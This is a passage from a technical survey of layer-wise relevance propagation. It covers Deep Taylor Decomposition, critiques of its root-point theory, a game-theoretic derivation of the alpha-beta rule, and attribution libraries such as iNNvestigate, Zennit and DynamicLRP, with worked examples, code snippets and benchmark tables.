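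The main complaint in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) is that this flexibility requires users to adjust gamma, epsilon, alpha and beta, or mix rules, for each dataset. The small network supports the objection, since gamma alone determined the sign of $x_1$'s relevance. Montavon and colleagues suggest trying several rules and keeping the one that does best on the pixel-removal test, which they call "pixel-flipping". This replaces personal taste with a measurement, but the winning composite's pixel-flipping score is then no longer independent evidence that its heatmaps are right.

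## What can be proved about the rules

A mathematical derivation could justify a propagation rule regardless of how its heatmaps look or score. Bach and colleagues designed their rules to conserve relevance, but many different rules do so. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues derived several rules from the Taylor expansion, a standard approximation in calculus. Later authors often cited this framework, Deep Taylor Decomposition, as the theoretical foundation of LRP.

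### Relevance from a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by starting from a nearby point and following the slope there. If the score is zero at the starting point $\tilde{x}$, called a root point, then

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. For a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Finding such a point for a whole deep network takes an expensive search that may fail, so Deep Taylor Decomposition expands one neuron at a time.

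It assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant $c_j$:

$$R_j = c_j \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

To find a root, one moves away from the actual inputs in some direction $v$ until the neuron's sum reaches zero. A step of length $t$ changes input *i* to $a_i - t v_i$ and lowers the sum by $t \sum_k v_k w_{kj}$, so the root lies at $t = z_j / \sum_k v_k w_{kj}$. The slope of $R_j$ with respect to input *i* is $c_j w_{ij}$. Multiplying the slope by the distance moved gives the share of that input:

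$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = c_j w_{ij} \cdot t v_i = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k v_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

The constant cancels, so the rule depends only on the direction. In the small network of the previous section, the neuron $h_2$ has weights 2 and −0.5, inputs 1 and 2, and an activation of 1. Its roots are the points where $2x_1 = 0.5x_2$. The table shows which root each rule uses and how the rule divides a relevance of 1 between the two inputs.

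| Rule | Direction $v_i$ | Root | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $a_i$ | (0, 0) | 2, −1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | $2a_i$ if the weight is positive, otherwise $a_i$ | (0.33, 1.33) | 1.33, −0.33 |
| z-plus | $a_i$ if the weight is positive, otherwise 0 | (0.5, 2) | 1, 0 |
| w-squared | $w_{ij}$ | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94, 0.06 |
| Box, limits 0 and 3 | $a_i - l_i$ if the weight is positive, $a_i - h_i$ if negative | (0.6, 2.4) | 0.8, 0.2 |

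The w-squared rule uses the nearest root, which may contain impossible values such as negative activations. The z-plus direction reduces only inputs with positive weights and stops before any falls below zero. The box rule keeps the root within the pixel limits. The gamma rule came later, in a 2019 overview of LRP. Its direction here follows *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022).

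Expanding around the point $\tilde{a}_i = a_i \varepsilon / (z_j + \varepsilon)$, which is not quite a root, gives exactly the shares that the epsilon rule assigns. For $h_2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this point is (0.5, 1), where the neuron still has an activation of 0.5. The inputs receive 1 and −0.5, and the stabiliser absorbs the remaining 0.5 of the relevance.

The derivation requires biases to be zero or negative, because with a positive bias the search for a root can move away from zero. For the neuron in the previous section whose signs reversed, with contributions of 1 and −1.5 and a bias of 1, the LRP-0 direction leads to a root at twice the actual inputs instead of between them and zero. Trained networks do have positive biases, which Montavon and colleagues treated as extra neurons that receive a share of the relevance.

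The 2015 paper proves that z-plus, w-squared and the box rule conserve relevance and never produce negative scores for a single layer of ReLU neurons whose activations are summed. This holds because the numerators in all three rules are non-negative and add up to the denominator, which is zero only if the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to divide. But the paper notes that two useless methods, spreading the score evenly over all pixels and giving all of it to the first pixel, have the same properties, so the theorem cannot show that relevance reaches the right pixels.

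The shares depend on the choice of root, which leaves a lot of freedom. If no weight is zero, then for any shares $s_i$ that add up to $R_j$, the root $\tilde{a}_i = a_i - s_i/(c_j w_{ij})$ produces them. Requiring the root to be a possible input rules out some ways of dividing $R_j$, but the table shows how different the remaining ones can be.

### Rules that are the same calculation

Other proofs show that methods with different names compute the same thing. For the match between LRP-0 and Gradient times Input in ReLU networks, the proof goes layer by layer. Suppose that $R_j = a_j \, \partial f / \partial a_j$ holds in one layer. An active neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the relevance in the layer below is

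$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

Inactive neurons have no relevance and pass no gradient, so they contribute to neither calculation. At the output, the relevance is *f* and the derivative of *f* with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there and therefore in every layer below. In the small network, the gradient is −1 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$, and multiplying these by the inputs gives the LRP-0 scores.

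Sixt and Landgraf credit Shrikumar and colleagues with noticing this equivalence first, in 2016.

The epsilon rule is also close to a gradient. Writing $g_j = R_j / a_j$ turns the rule into

$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij} \, \frac{z_j}{z_j + \varepsilon} \, g_j$$

for active neurons, which is ordinary backpropagation except that the fraction replaces the ReLU's slope of 1. In 2018, Ancona and colleagues described several attribution methods as gradients modified in this way. Their account leaves out the alpha-beta rule, according to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026). One obstacle is that alpha-beta scales the positive and negative contributions to the same neuron by different factors, so no single replacement slope per neuron can reproduce it.

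Ignoring biases, the z-plus rule is also equivalent to Excitation Backprop. Excitation Backprop follows a random walk from the output to the input, in which a walker at neuron *j* moves to input *i* with probability proportional to $a_i w_{ij}^+$. The probability of arriving at an input is a sum over all the neurons from which the walker can come, just as z-plus adds up shares of relevance. Multiplying the arrival probabilities by the output score gives the z-plus heatmap, and *Playing the Network Backward* lists the two as the same rule. A comparison of methods that includes both therefore counts one method twice.

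### The objection to root points

In a deep network, $c_j$ is not really a constant. If the layer above used z-plus, then

$$R_j = a_j \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+ R_k}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}$$

and the sum plays the role of $c_j$. It depends on the activations, but Montavon and colleagues argued that the dependence is weak and treated the sum as fixed. This shortcut allows z-plus in every layer except the first, which can use another rule, and it needs no search for roots. They tested it on images of two handwritten digits, where the network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor. The pixel scores added up to the network's output, while a single Taylor expansion of the whole network lost much of the relevance.

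The small network shows how the assumption can fail. With z-plus at the output, $h_1$ receives the whole score, so its relevance is $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $-x_1 + 1.5x_2$ for inputs near (1, 2). The shortcut instead fixes $c_1$ at 2/3 and uses $\frac{2}{3}(x_1 + x_2)$. Both expressions equal 2 at the actual input. If $x_1$ rises to 1.1, the true relevance of $h_1$ falls to 1.9, but the shortcut gives 2.07. Z-plus gives $x_1$ a positive score because $c_1$ is held fixed. Expanding the true expression from the origin gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 3, as in LRP-0.

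Sixt and Landgraf made a more general objection. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each one. A first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input, but can be arbitrarily wrong otherwise. They proved that applying the expansion layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root is valid, and then considered two cases.

If the roots stay constant within a region, the final scores are the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root. With a root at zero, this is Gradient times Input. Deep Taylor Decomposition was supposed to improve on the noisy gradient, but with constant roots it only reproduces that gradient.

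Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation if the roots change with the input, because it places no limits on the derivative of the root. Computing a layer's relevance requires differentiating the relevance of the layer above, which contains the root. In one dimension, with slope *g*, the relevance of the layer above is $g \cdot (a - \tilde{a}(a))$ and its derivative is $g \cdot (1 - \tilde{a}'(a))$. Two ways of choosing roots can therefore pick the same root for the current input but lead to different heatmaps, because their derivatives $\tilde{a}'$ differ.

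In practice, software uses the shortcut and never checks its roots. Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots explicitly for a random network with three layers of ten neurons, using 1,000 random inputs. The LRP-0, gamma, w-squared and z-plus rules all placed some roots in a different linear region from the input. Some roots produced the same network output as the input, so the difference between root and input could not explain the output. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but because this network was untrained, the result doesn't show how often trained classifiers have the problem.

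Requiring non-positive biases does not solve the problem either. A neuron with a bias of −1 has zero activation when all its inputs are zero, but its gradient there is also zero. The origin therefore belongs to a different region from any input that activates the neuron.

Sixt and Landgraf also trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects. They compared 1,000 z-plus heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as another shape. The heatmaps looked the same for both answers, although they changed when the question changed. A theorem about products of non-negative matrices, which is related to the randomisation tests, explains why changing the answer made no visible difference.

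The objection removes a reason to trust z-plus and the other derived rules, but does not prove their heatmaps wrong. A rule without a sound derivation may still do well on tests, but the choice of rule then depends entirely on those tests or on the user's judgement. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the 2019 overview itself advised asking people which kind of explanation they find most understandable.

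### The backward pass as a two-player game

Deep Taylor Decomposition also does not derive the alpha-beta rule in general, only for $\beta = 0$. *Playing the Network Backward*, from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and other institutions in Berlin and Dublin, derives the whole alpha-beta family without root points. It builds on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a game played from the output back to the inputs.

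The simpler of the paper's two games, the Stopping Game, reproduces the gradient. Its two players are plus and minus, and plus has the first turn, at the output neuron. The player whose turn it is either stops, which ends the game without further payoff, or continues. If the player continues, the game moves to one of the neuron's inputs, chosen at random with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the other player. All later payoffs are multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights, which reverses the scaling of weights into probabilities. Biases add payoffs along the way, and when the game reaches an input feature, the player whose turn it is receives the feature's value.

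Each player wants the largest possible lead over the other. The best policy is to continue exactly when the neuron's sum is positive, which is also when a ReLU passes on its input. The paper proves that the gradient can be calculated by counting how often play reaches each input feature on plus's turn, subtracting the visits on minus's turn, and weighting every path by its multipliers.

In the small network, play moves from the output to $h_1$ on plus's turn or to $h_2$ on minus's turn, each with a weighted count of 1. From $h_1$ it reaches both inputs with a count of 1, still on plus's turn. From $h_2$ it reaches $x_1$ with a count of 2 on minus's turn, and $x_2$ with a count of 0.5 on plus's turn, because the negative weight switches the turn back. Subtracting minus's total from plus's gives the gradient, which is $1 - 2 = -1$ for $x_1$ and $(1 + 0.5) - 0 = 1.5$ for $x_2$.

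The alpha-beta rule depends on activations as well as weights, so the paper uses a second game, the Routing Game, in which the players choose the path. A coin toss first decides whether play follows the neuron's positive or negative contributions, and the turn passes if they are negative. The player whose turn it is then picks an input. The payoff is the logarithm of that input's contribution, plus a bonus for spreading choices over several inputs, scaled by a temperature $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, the best policy picks each input with probability proportional to its contribution, which is how alpha-beta divides relevance on each side. Paths through the positive side then get a factor of $2\alpha$ and paths through the negative side $2\beta$, where the 2 cancels the coin toss's probability of one half.

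The second theorem states that the alpha-beta relevance equals the output score times the difference between plus's and minus's weighted visits. With alpha 2 and beta 1, the small network gives differences of −0.67 for $x_1$ and 3.67 for $x_2$. Multiplying these by the output of 2 gives −1.33 and 7.33, the same scores as in the previous section. The theorem therefore also reproduces the rule's failure to conserve relevance.

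The stabiliser $\varepsilon$ gives the player another way to end the game, with a payoff of $\log \varepsilon$. A player facing contributions that total *S* takes this option with probability $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + S)$. At the paper's default of 0.5, the positive or negative side of a neuron loses about 14% of its relevance if its contributions total 3, and 83% if they total 0.1. This assumes that $\varepsilon$ is added separately to the positive and negative denominators, as in common software. The theorem does not cover the epsilon rule, which has a single denominator, or the gamma rule.

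The results are exact for ReLU networks. A transformer uses attention weights to set how strongly each part of the input draws on every other part, and the results hold there only if these weights and certain other internal quantities are kept fixed. Relevance then flows through the values being combined but not through the calculation of the weights, so the heatmap cannot show why the network attended to one place rather than another.

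The paper acknowledges that a network does not determine a unique game and that other games might offer other insights. The payoffs and path factors were chosen so that the best play reproduces known rules. The theorem gives $\alpha$ and $\beta$ a clear meaning as weights on supporting and opposing paths, but it provides no reason to prefer $\alpha = 2$ to $\alpha = 1$.

### Measuring the distance between two calculations

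The game offers a new way to compare networks. Best play produces a probability for every path from the output towards the input, and the heatmap only summarises where these paths end. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore compares the paths themselves, using the Hellinger distance between two path distributions $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$:

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\zeta} \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta) \, \Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

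Here $\zeta$ runs over all paths. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. One backward pass is enough to compute it.

The experiment replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. An attribution method that depends on what the network learned should then give a different result. In both games, the distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomised and stayed near the level found between fully random networks. The heatmaps changed less. On ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the alpha-beta heatmaps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals even after full randomisation, the highest of any method tested. Across images, the distance was almost unrelated to heatmap similarity (absolute rank correlation at most 0.19).

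The backward calculation therefore depends on the learned weights, but much of that dependence is lost when the paths are summed into a heatmap. The paper acknowledges that the heatmaps, which are all that users see, still fail the test.

A large distance is also easy to reach in a deep network, because the overlaps in each layer are multiplied together. If two networks overlapped by 0.8 in each of 16 layers, their total overlap would be about 0.03 and the distance 0.99. Some evidence suggests that the measure can still make finer distinctions. It increased steadily as noise was added to an image, and on every network it distinguished same-class image pairs from different-class pairs for at least one of the two games.

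### Localisation without faithfulness

The game also suggests changes to the rules. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ concentrates relevance on the largest contributions. For example, a player choosing between contributions of 1 and 2 picks the larger with probability 2/3 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.8 at $\tau = 0.5$. A "risk-averse" player avoids paths that are sensitive to noise in the input. Another change is to average the heatmaps of 50 slightly rotated, shifted or mirrored copies of the image, which removes the grid pattern left by the patches. The theorems do not cover any of these changes.

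*Playing the Network Backward* tested them on images from 50 ImageNet classes with exact outlines of the objects. For every method with adjustable settings, including the existing ones, it used 50 images to choose the settings and 565 others to measure the results. The table shows the main figures for ViT-B/16, with settings chosen for good localisation. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers that also propagates relevance through the attention calculation.

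| Method | Relevance inside the object (higher is better) | Output during pixel removal (lower is better) | Largest change under small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| LRP with gamma | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1, as in the theorem | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
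| Modified game | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| Modified game with averaging | 0.698 | 7.80 | 0.441 |

The modified game places more relevance inside the object than any other method tested. The rule that the theorem describes does no better than SmoothGrad on this measure, so the lead comes from modifications that the theorem does not cover. However, removing the pixels ranked highest by the modified game lowers the output less than removing those ranked highest by either LRP method. Its heatmaps are also more than four times as sensitive to small input changes as those of the unmodified rule. Choosing the game's settings for faithfulness instead improved the removal score to 6.78, which is still worse than AttnLRP's.

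On both convolutional networks, the modified game again did best on localisation, while LRP rules did better on pixel removal. On VGG-16, the game scored 0.685 for localisation and the epsilon rule came second with 0.613. The lead was much smaller on ResNet-50, where the game scored 0.719 and the gamma rule 0.711. The game's localisation lead on ViT-B/16 carried over to a second dataset, Pascal VOC, where it scored 0.459 against 0.413 for the best competing method. The game kept its earlier settings for this test, although the competitors' settings were chosen afresh.

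Around the chosen settings for ViT-B/16, raising the temperature $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 reduced the share of relevance inside the object from 0.723 to 0.461, as the heatmaps spread to the surroundings. A sharper heatmap can therefore score better on this measure even if it leaves out background that the network relied on.

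## How one library runs many explanation methods

Because the proofs do not single out one rule, users have to compare methods on the network they want to explain. In the late 2010s, researchers usually released a method with their own code, written for one framework. The LRP Toolbox had its fast version in Caffe, DeepLIFT used Keras and LIME used scikit-learn. To compare methods, users had to convert the trained network for each program or rewrite the methods, and a mistake in the rewriting could cause a difference between two heatmaps.

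In *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!*, Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) presented a Python library that runs many explanation methods on the same Keras model. They noted that existing packages covered either only gradient- and perturbation-based methods or a single algorithm. They called the output an "analysis" rather than an "explanation" because the methods are based on different assumptions and have different goals.

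### Creating an analyser

The user passes a trained model and the name of a method to one function, which returns an analyser object. The analyser then takes images and returns an attribution for each:

```python
analyzer = innvestigate.create_analyzer("smoothgrad", model)
heatmaps = analyzer.analyze(images)
```

To switch methods in iNNvestigate, the user changes the method's name and leaves the rest of the program the same. The older LRP Toolbox and DeepLIFT code required the user to first export the model to a configuration file. By default, iNNvestigate explains the class with the highest score, but the user can choose another by its index. A helper function removes the softmax so that the analysis starts from the logit.

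The 2019 interface had an extra step, `analyzer.fit`, for methods that learn from training data. PatternNet and PatternAttribution need it because they estimate, for each neuron, which direction in the data carries signal and which carries noise. During the backward pass, PatternNet replaces the weights with the signal directions, called patterns, while PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by the patterns. According to Alber and colleagues, learning the patterns on a dataset the size of ImageNet took less than an hour on one GPU.

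Version 2.0.1 removed the fitting step, according to *Recent Releases of innvestigate* on Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source projects. PatternNet is also missing from version 2.0, although the 2019 paper presented a reference implementation of it as one of the library's main contributions. Anyone repeating the original comparison therefore needs a version older than 2.0.

### One backward traversal

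The methods in iNNvestigate all carry some quantity from the output back to the input, so they can share the code that moves through the network. Alber describes this shared code in detail. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are layers, because modern networks are not simple chains. In a residual network, for instance, the input to a block of layers passes through the block and also skips around it, and the network adds the two results. The library handles such graphs in four steps:

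1. It assigns each layer a backward mapping, using conditions such as "this layer is convolutional".
2. It orders the layers so that the backward pass reaches a layer only after every layer that uses its output.
3. It starts at the output and applies the mappings in that order.
4. Where one layer's output went to several others, it adds up the values that come back.

A mapping is a function that takes a layer's inputs, its outputs and the values passed back from later layers, and returns values for the inputs. If a method supplies no mapping for a layer, the library uses the ordinary gradient, so a method with no mappings at all is the plain gradient method.

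A library can also replace the gradient of each layer type before constructing the model. This is easier to program, but Alber prefers to assign mappings to a finished model. The conditions can then depend on a layer's position, several methods can share a forward pass, and the library can first merge batch normalisation into neighbouring layers.

### Guided Backprop and z-plus in a few lines

Guided Backprop differs from the gradient only at ReLUs, so its mapping needs just two lines, shown here in simplified form:

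```python
signal = relu(signal)
return gradient(Y, X, signal)
```

`X` and `Y` are the layer's inputs and outputs, and the last line propagates the signal backward using the ordinary gradient. In the small network with output $h_1 - h_2$, the signals arriving at the hidden neurons are 1 and −1. The first line changes them to 1 and 0, so both inputs receive 1. The unmodified gradient is −1 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$, so Guided Backprop hides that a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the output.

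The z-plus rule looks harder because it divides relevance in proportion to contributions, which a gradient does not do. Alber first wrote one version for two-dimensional convolutions and another for fully connected layers. Other kinds of convolution would each have needed their own version. Automatic differentiation, the part of a deep-learning framework that calculates gradients, makes this unnecessary. For inputs that are zero or positive, the rule can be rearranged as

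$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}^+ s_j, \qquad s_j = \frac{R_j}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}$$

The sum over *j* is what the framework computes when it carries the values $s_j$ backward through a layer with weights $w^+$. The rule therefore becomes a gradient calculation with a division before it and a multiplication after it:

```python
layer_plus = copy(layer, weights=maximum(W, 0), bias=None)
Z = layer_plus(X)
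S = R / Z
return X * gradient(Z, X, S)
```

When z-plus runs in both layers of the small network, the hidden neurons have relevances of 2 and 0. With negative weights removed, their sums are 3 and 2, and dividing the relevances by these sums gives `S` values of 0.67 and 0. The gradient step gives 0.67 for both inputs. Multiplying by the input values 1 and 2 gives 0.67 and 1.33, the same scores as the direct calculation.

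The framework can already run every kind of convolution backward, including its shared weights, step sizes and padding, so the same four lines work for all of them. Other rules need only small changes. The epsilon rule keeps the original weights and bias and adds the stabiliser to `Z`. When the inputs are non-negative and there is no bias, the alpha-beta rule runs the calculation once with the positive weights and once with the negative ones, then combines the results with factors $\alpha$ and $-\beta$.

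Even short code can contain choices that affect the scores. Alber's gradient version drops the bias, so the inputs also receive the relevance that a positive bias would have absorbed. The printed code also divides by `Z` without a stabiliser, so a neuron with no positive contributions and no relevance gives zero divided by zero. The invalid result can spread to every input below that neuron.

A method can also use different mappings for different layers. Alber's LRP example registers the epsilon rule for fully connected layers and alpha 1 beta 0 for convolutional layers, so a composite needs only two conditions.

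### From the gradient to SmoothGrad

Some methods leave the backward pass unchanged but run it repeatedly and combine the results. iNNvestigate implements these as wrappers around an existing analyser. For SmoothGrad, the wrapper calls the gradient analyser on noisy copies of the image and averages the attributions. Putting the same wrapper around an LRP analyser produces a smoothed LRP heatmap.

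This separation makes it easier to tell why one method does better than another. If smoothed LRP does better than plain LRP, the improvement must come from the averaging, since everything else is identical. If the two methods were written as independent programs, the improvement could also come from a different bias setting or image scaling.

### What iNNvestigate covers

The 2019 version supported these methods:

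- the gradient, Gradient times Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients
- Guided Backprop and Deconvnet, which applies a ReLU to the backward signal but ignores which neurons were active
- PatternNet and PatternAttribution
- Deep Taylor Decomposition
- LRP with the LRP-0, epsilon and alpha-beta rules, and some ready-made composites.

The library does not include LIME, SHAP or occlusion, so its common interface does not cover most black-box methods. It has an analyser that returns random noise, which is a useful baseline for any test, and it implements perturbation analysis, also called pixel-flipping.

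The paper's figure shows ten methods applied to a photograph that four networks classify as "baseball". A cell is blank where a method does not support a network's architecture. Even with a common interface, then, a comparison across architectures may have to leave some methods out.

The figure also gives each network's logit and probability for "baseball". VGG-16 has a logit of 17.28 and a probability of 0.54, while NASNet, a network designed by automated search, has 9.86 and 0.94. LRP distributes the logit, so a rule that conserves relevance would distribute almost twice as much relevance in VGG-16 as in NASNet, even though VGG-16 is less confident. Absolute relevance scores are therefore unsuitable for comparing networks.

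Sharing code also made the methods faster. Alber timed three algorithms on 512 images with VGG-16 and found iNNvestigate up to 29 times as fast as the LRP Toolbox when both ran on a CPU. The factor rose to 510 when iNNvestigate ran on a GPU and the toolbox stayed on the CPU, but much of that gain came from the hardware. iNNvestigate took up to three times as long to set up, but its faster runs made up for this after a few images.

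### How Zennit replaces the gradient

Zennit extends the gradient trick by using PyTorch's own backward pass to propagate relevance. As Anders and colleagues describe, it does this with hooks, which are functions that a program can attach to a layer (a "module" in PyTorch) and that run whenever data passes through it.

Zennit inserts an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, just before a layer. During the backward pass, a hook on the layer's output stores the relevance that arrives there. When the pass reaches the identity function, another hook applies the propagation rule and overwrites the layer's gradient with the result. The layer below then receives relevance instead of a gradient. Computing the gradient of the output with respect to the image in PyTorch therefore returns the LRP attribution. Removing the hooks restores the model's normal behaviour.

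A programmer adds a rule by specifying how it changes a layer's inputs and weights and how it combines the results, and the shared code carries out the remaining steps.

Zennit's *Getting started* explains that the library needs models that consist entirely of PyTorch modules, including the activation functions. Many programmers call activation functions directly, which leaves no module for Zennit to hook, so the ordinary gradient applies there. For a smooth activation function with a slope of 0.5 at the current input, this would halve the relevance, whereas LRP is supposed to pass it through unchanged.

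### Composites, canonisers and attributors

A Zennit composite assigns rules to layers by type, name or position. If several assignments match a layer, the composite uses the first, so users can override a built-in composite by putting their own assignments ahead of it, for example to replace the box rule at the input with the flat rule. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* warns that a layer without a matching rule keeps its ordinary gradient. The ordinary gradient is correct for winner-take-all max pooling but wrong for layers that need a relevance rule.

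Canonisers rewrite the model while a composite is active and restore it afterwards. One merges batch normalisation into the neighbouring linear layer. Another handles the additions in residual networks, which model code usually expresses with a plus sign instead of a module. The gradient of a sum is 1 for each term, so without a rule both terms would receive the full relevance. If terms of 3 and 1 share a relevance of 4, each would receive 4, doubling the total. Zennit's canoniser for ResNet replaces the plus sign with a module, and a normalising rule then gives the two terms 3 and 1. ResNet-50 has 16 such additions, so in principle leaving out the canoniser could multiply the total relevance by $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

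Canonisers change the model itself, so saving its weights while one is active stores the altered weights. Some rules also change the weights briefly during the backward pass, which can cause errors if several threads use the model at once.

An attributor runs the forward and backward passes. The simplest one calculates the gradient, and adding a composite turns the result into LRP:

```python
composite = EpsilonPlusFlat(canonizers=[ResNetCanonizer()])
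with Gradient(model=model, composite=composite) as attributor:
    scores, relevance = attributor(image, start)
```

This composite uses the epsilon rule in fully connected layers, the z-plus rule in convolutional layers and the flat rule at the input. Replacing `Gradient` with the SmoothGrad attributor averages LRP attributions over noisy copies of the input, which iNNvestigate's wrapper can also do. Adding a composite to the occlusion attributor has no effect, because occlusion doesn't use a backward pass.

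The value `start` sets the relevance at the output. In the example on Zennit's package page, it is 1 for the chosen class, instead of the logit, and 0 for all others. Under every rule, the scores are proportional to the relevance passed in, so this divides them all by the logit. For the small network, LRP-0 then gives −0.5 and 1.5 instead of −1 and 3, and a heatmap scaled by its largest score looks the same. For the class with the score $h_2 - h_1$, however, the logit is −2, so the division reverses every sign, and the scores of 1 and −3 become −0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying the result by the logit restores the original scores.

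The LRP procedure that Alber describes starts from the output value itself. Two correct implementations of the same rule can therefore produce relevance scores with opposite signs for a class with a negative logit.

### The libraries compared

Anders and colleagues compared Zennit with other Python libraries in the January 2026 version of their paper. The table combines their comparison with the projects' documentation and repository records.

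| Library | Framework | LRP rules | Adding or assigning rules | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP Toolbox | Caffe, Matlab, Python | a range of recommended rules | more code than in iNNvestigate, according to Alber | no longer active |
| DeepExplain | TensorFlow, Keras | epsilon | no assignment of rules to layers | none since August 2020 |
| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow, Keras | LRP-0, epsilon, alpha-beta, composites | write a mapping and a condition | last code upload recorded in April 2025 |
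| Captum | PyTorch | epsilon by default; the code also has gamma and alpha 1 beta 0 | set the rule on each layer | not marked as unmaintained by Anders and colleagues |
| Zennit | PyTorch | epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta, z-plus, flat, box and others | write a hook and add it to a composite | version 1.0.0, under active development |

Captum is a general attribution library for PyTorch that includes LRP alongside DeepLIFT, LIME and Shapley values. Its LRP code has the epsilon rule and two others, and lets users choose a rule for each layer. Anders and colleagues understate this when they write that it supports only the epsilon rule and has no interface for custom rules or for assigning rules to layers. But Captum has no ready-made composites like Zennit's, so users who run it on an image classifier without choosing rules get the epsilon rule throughout, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues advise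 against for deep convolutional networks.

Anders and colleagues say that custom rules and composites take significant effort in iNNvestigate, but Alber's examples need only a short class for each, so the criticism is partly a matter of degree. Lapuschkin, Samek and Müller co-wrote both library papers, so this is not simply a dispute between competing teams. A clearer disadvantage is that iNNvestigate relies on an older way of running TensorFlow. The project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *innvestigate*, require users to switch off eager execution, TensorFlow 2's default mode of running each operation immediately, and list support only up to TensorFlow 2.14.

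In 2024, the newest version listed in iNNvestigate's *Releases* was 2.1.2. According to Ecosyste.ms, code was last uploaded on 11 April 2025, and the project had 61 open issues that September. The owner had not archived the project, so it could still be changed.

The R package innsight offers the epsilon and alpha-beta rules alongside gradient methods and DeepLIFT. RelevancePropagation.jl, part of the Julia-XAI project, has a wider choice of rules than innsight and, like Zennit, assigns them through composites. Adrian Hill, who published iNNvestigate's 2.0 releases, also develops the Julia library.

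### DynamicLRP: rules for operations instead of layers

Zennit and iNNvestigate need a rule for every type of layer, and designers of new networks keep inventing layers. LxT, the software for AttnLRP, builds on Zennit and uses a modified copy of each supported model's code. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead propose assigning rules to elementary operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. Every layer is a combination of such operations, and there are far fewer operations than types of layer. Their software, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations.

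DynamicLRP follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records for calculating gradients, which stores only the values needed for that calculation. For $c = a + b$, the gradient is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch does not keep *a* and *b*, but LRP needs them to calculate how much relevance each term receives.

The solution is a "promise", which postpones the division until the software has recovered the missing values:

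1. At the addition, DynamicLRP stores the incoming relevance and creates one branch for each missing value.
2. Each branch continues down the graph. At every operation it passes, it records how to repeat the forward calculation and how to pass relevance through.
3. When a branch reaches an operation whose output can be recovered from stored values, it repeats the recorded forward steps to rebuild the missing term.
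4. Once all the terms are available, the software divides the relevance and sends the shares down through the recorded steps.

For example, if *a* came from a stored value through two reshapes, the branch repeats both to recover *a*. Relevance then passes back through these reshapes without a second search of the graph.

Residual connections can cause a deadlock, where one branch waits at an operation until the promise is complete, while the other cannot continue until that operation has passed on its relevance. DynamicLRP avoids this by letting branches search ahead for their values before relevance arrives. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the running time grows no faster with graph size than that of an ordinary backward pass, but the promises take extra memory because they hold intermediate values.

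For addition, the paper proposes dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. If the small network added $h_1 = 3$ and $-h_2 = -1$, this rule would split a relevance of 2 into 1.5 and 0.5, whereas LRP-0 gives 3 and −1. Bach and colleagues used this kind of division as a counterexample because it loses the distinction between evidence for and against the output.

### Coverage, speed and accuracy

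Lee and Millan Arias checked the graphs of 15 networks for images, text and audio. DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations, or 99.92%, without any code written for a particular network. Of the 25 missing operations, 24 were in the language model Mamba-130m, which has 24 layers, so each layer probably contains one. The overall percentage overstates support for Mamba, although Lee and Millan Arias say that an existing rule could easily be extended to cover the gap. Coverage means only that a rule exists for an operation, and they tested the resulting attributions on four networks.

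For two image classifiers, it removed pixels in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. Each run gives a curve of the network's output, and the score in the table is the area between the two curves.

| Network | Software | Pixel-removal score (higher is better) | Iterations per second | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
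| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
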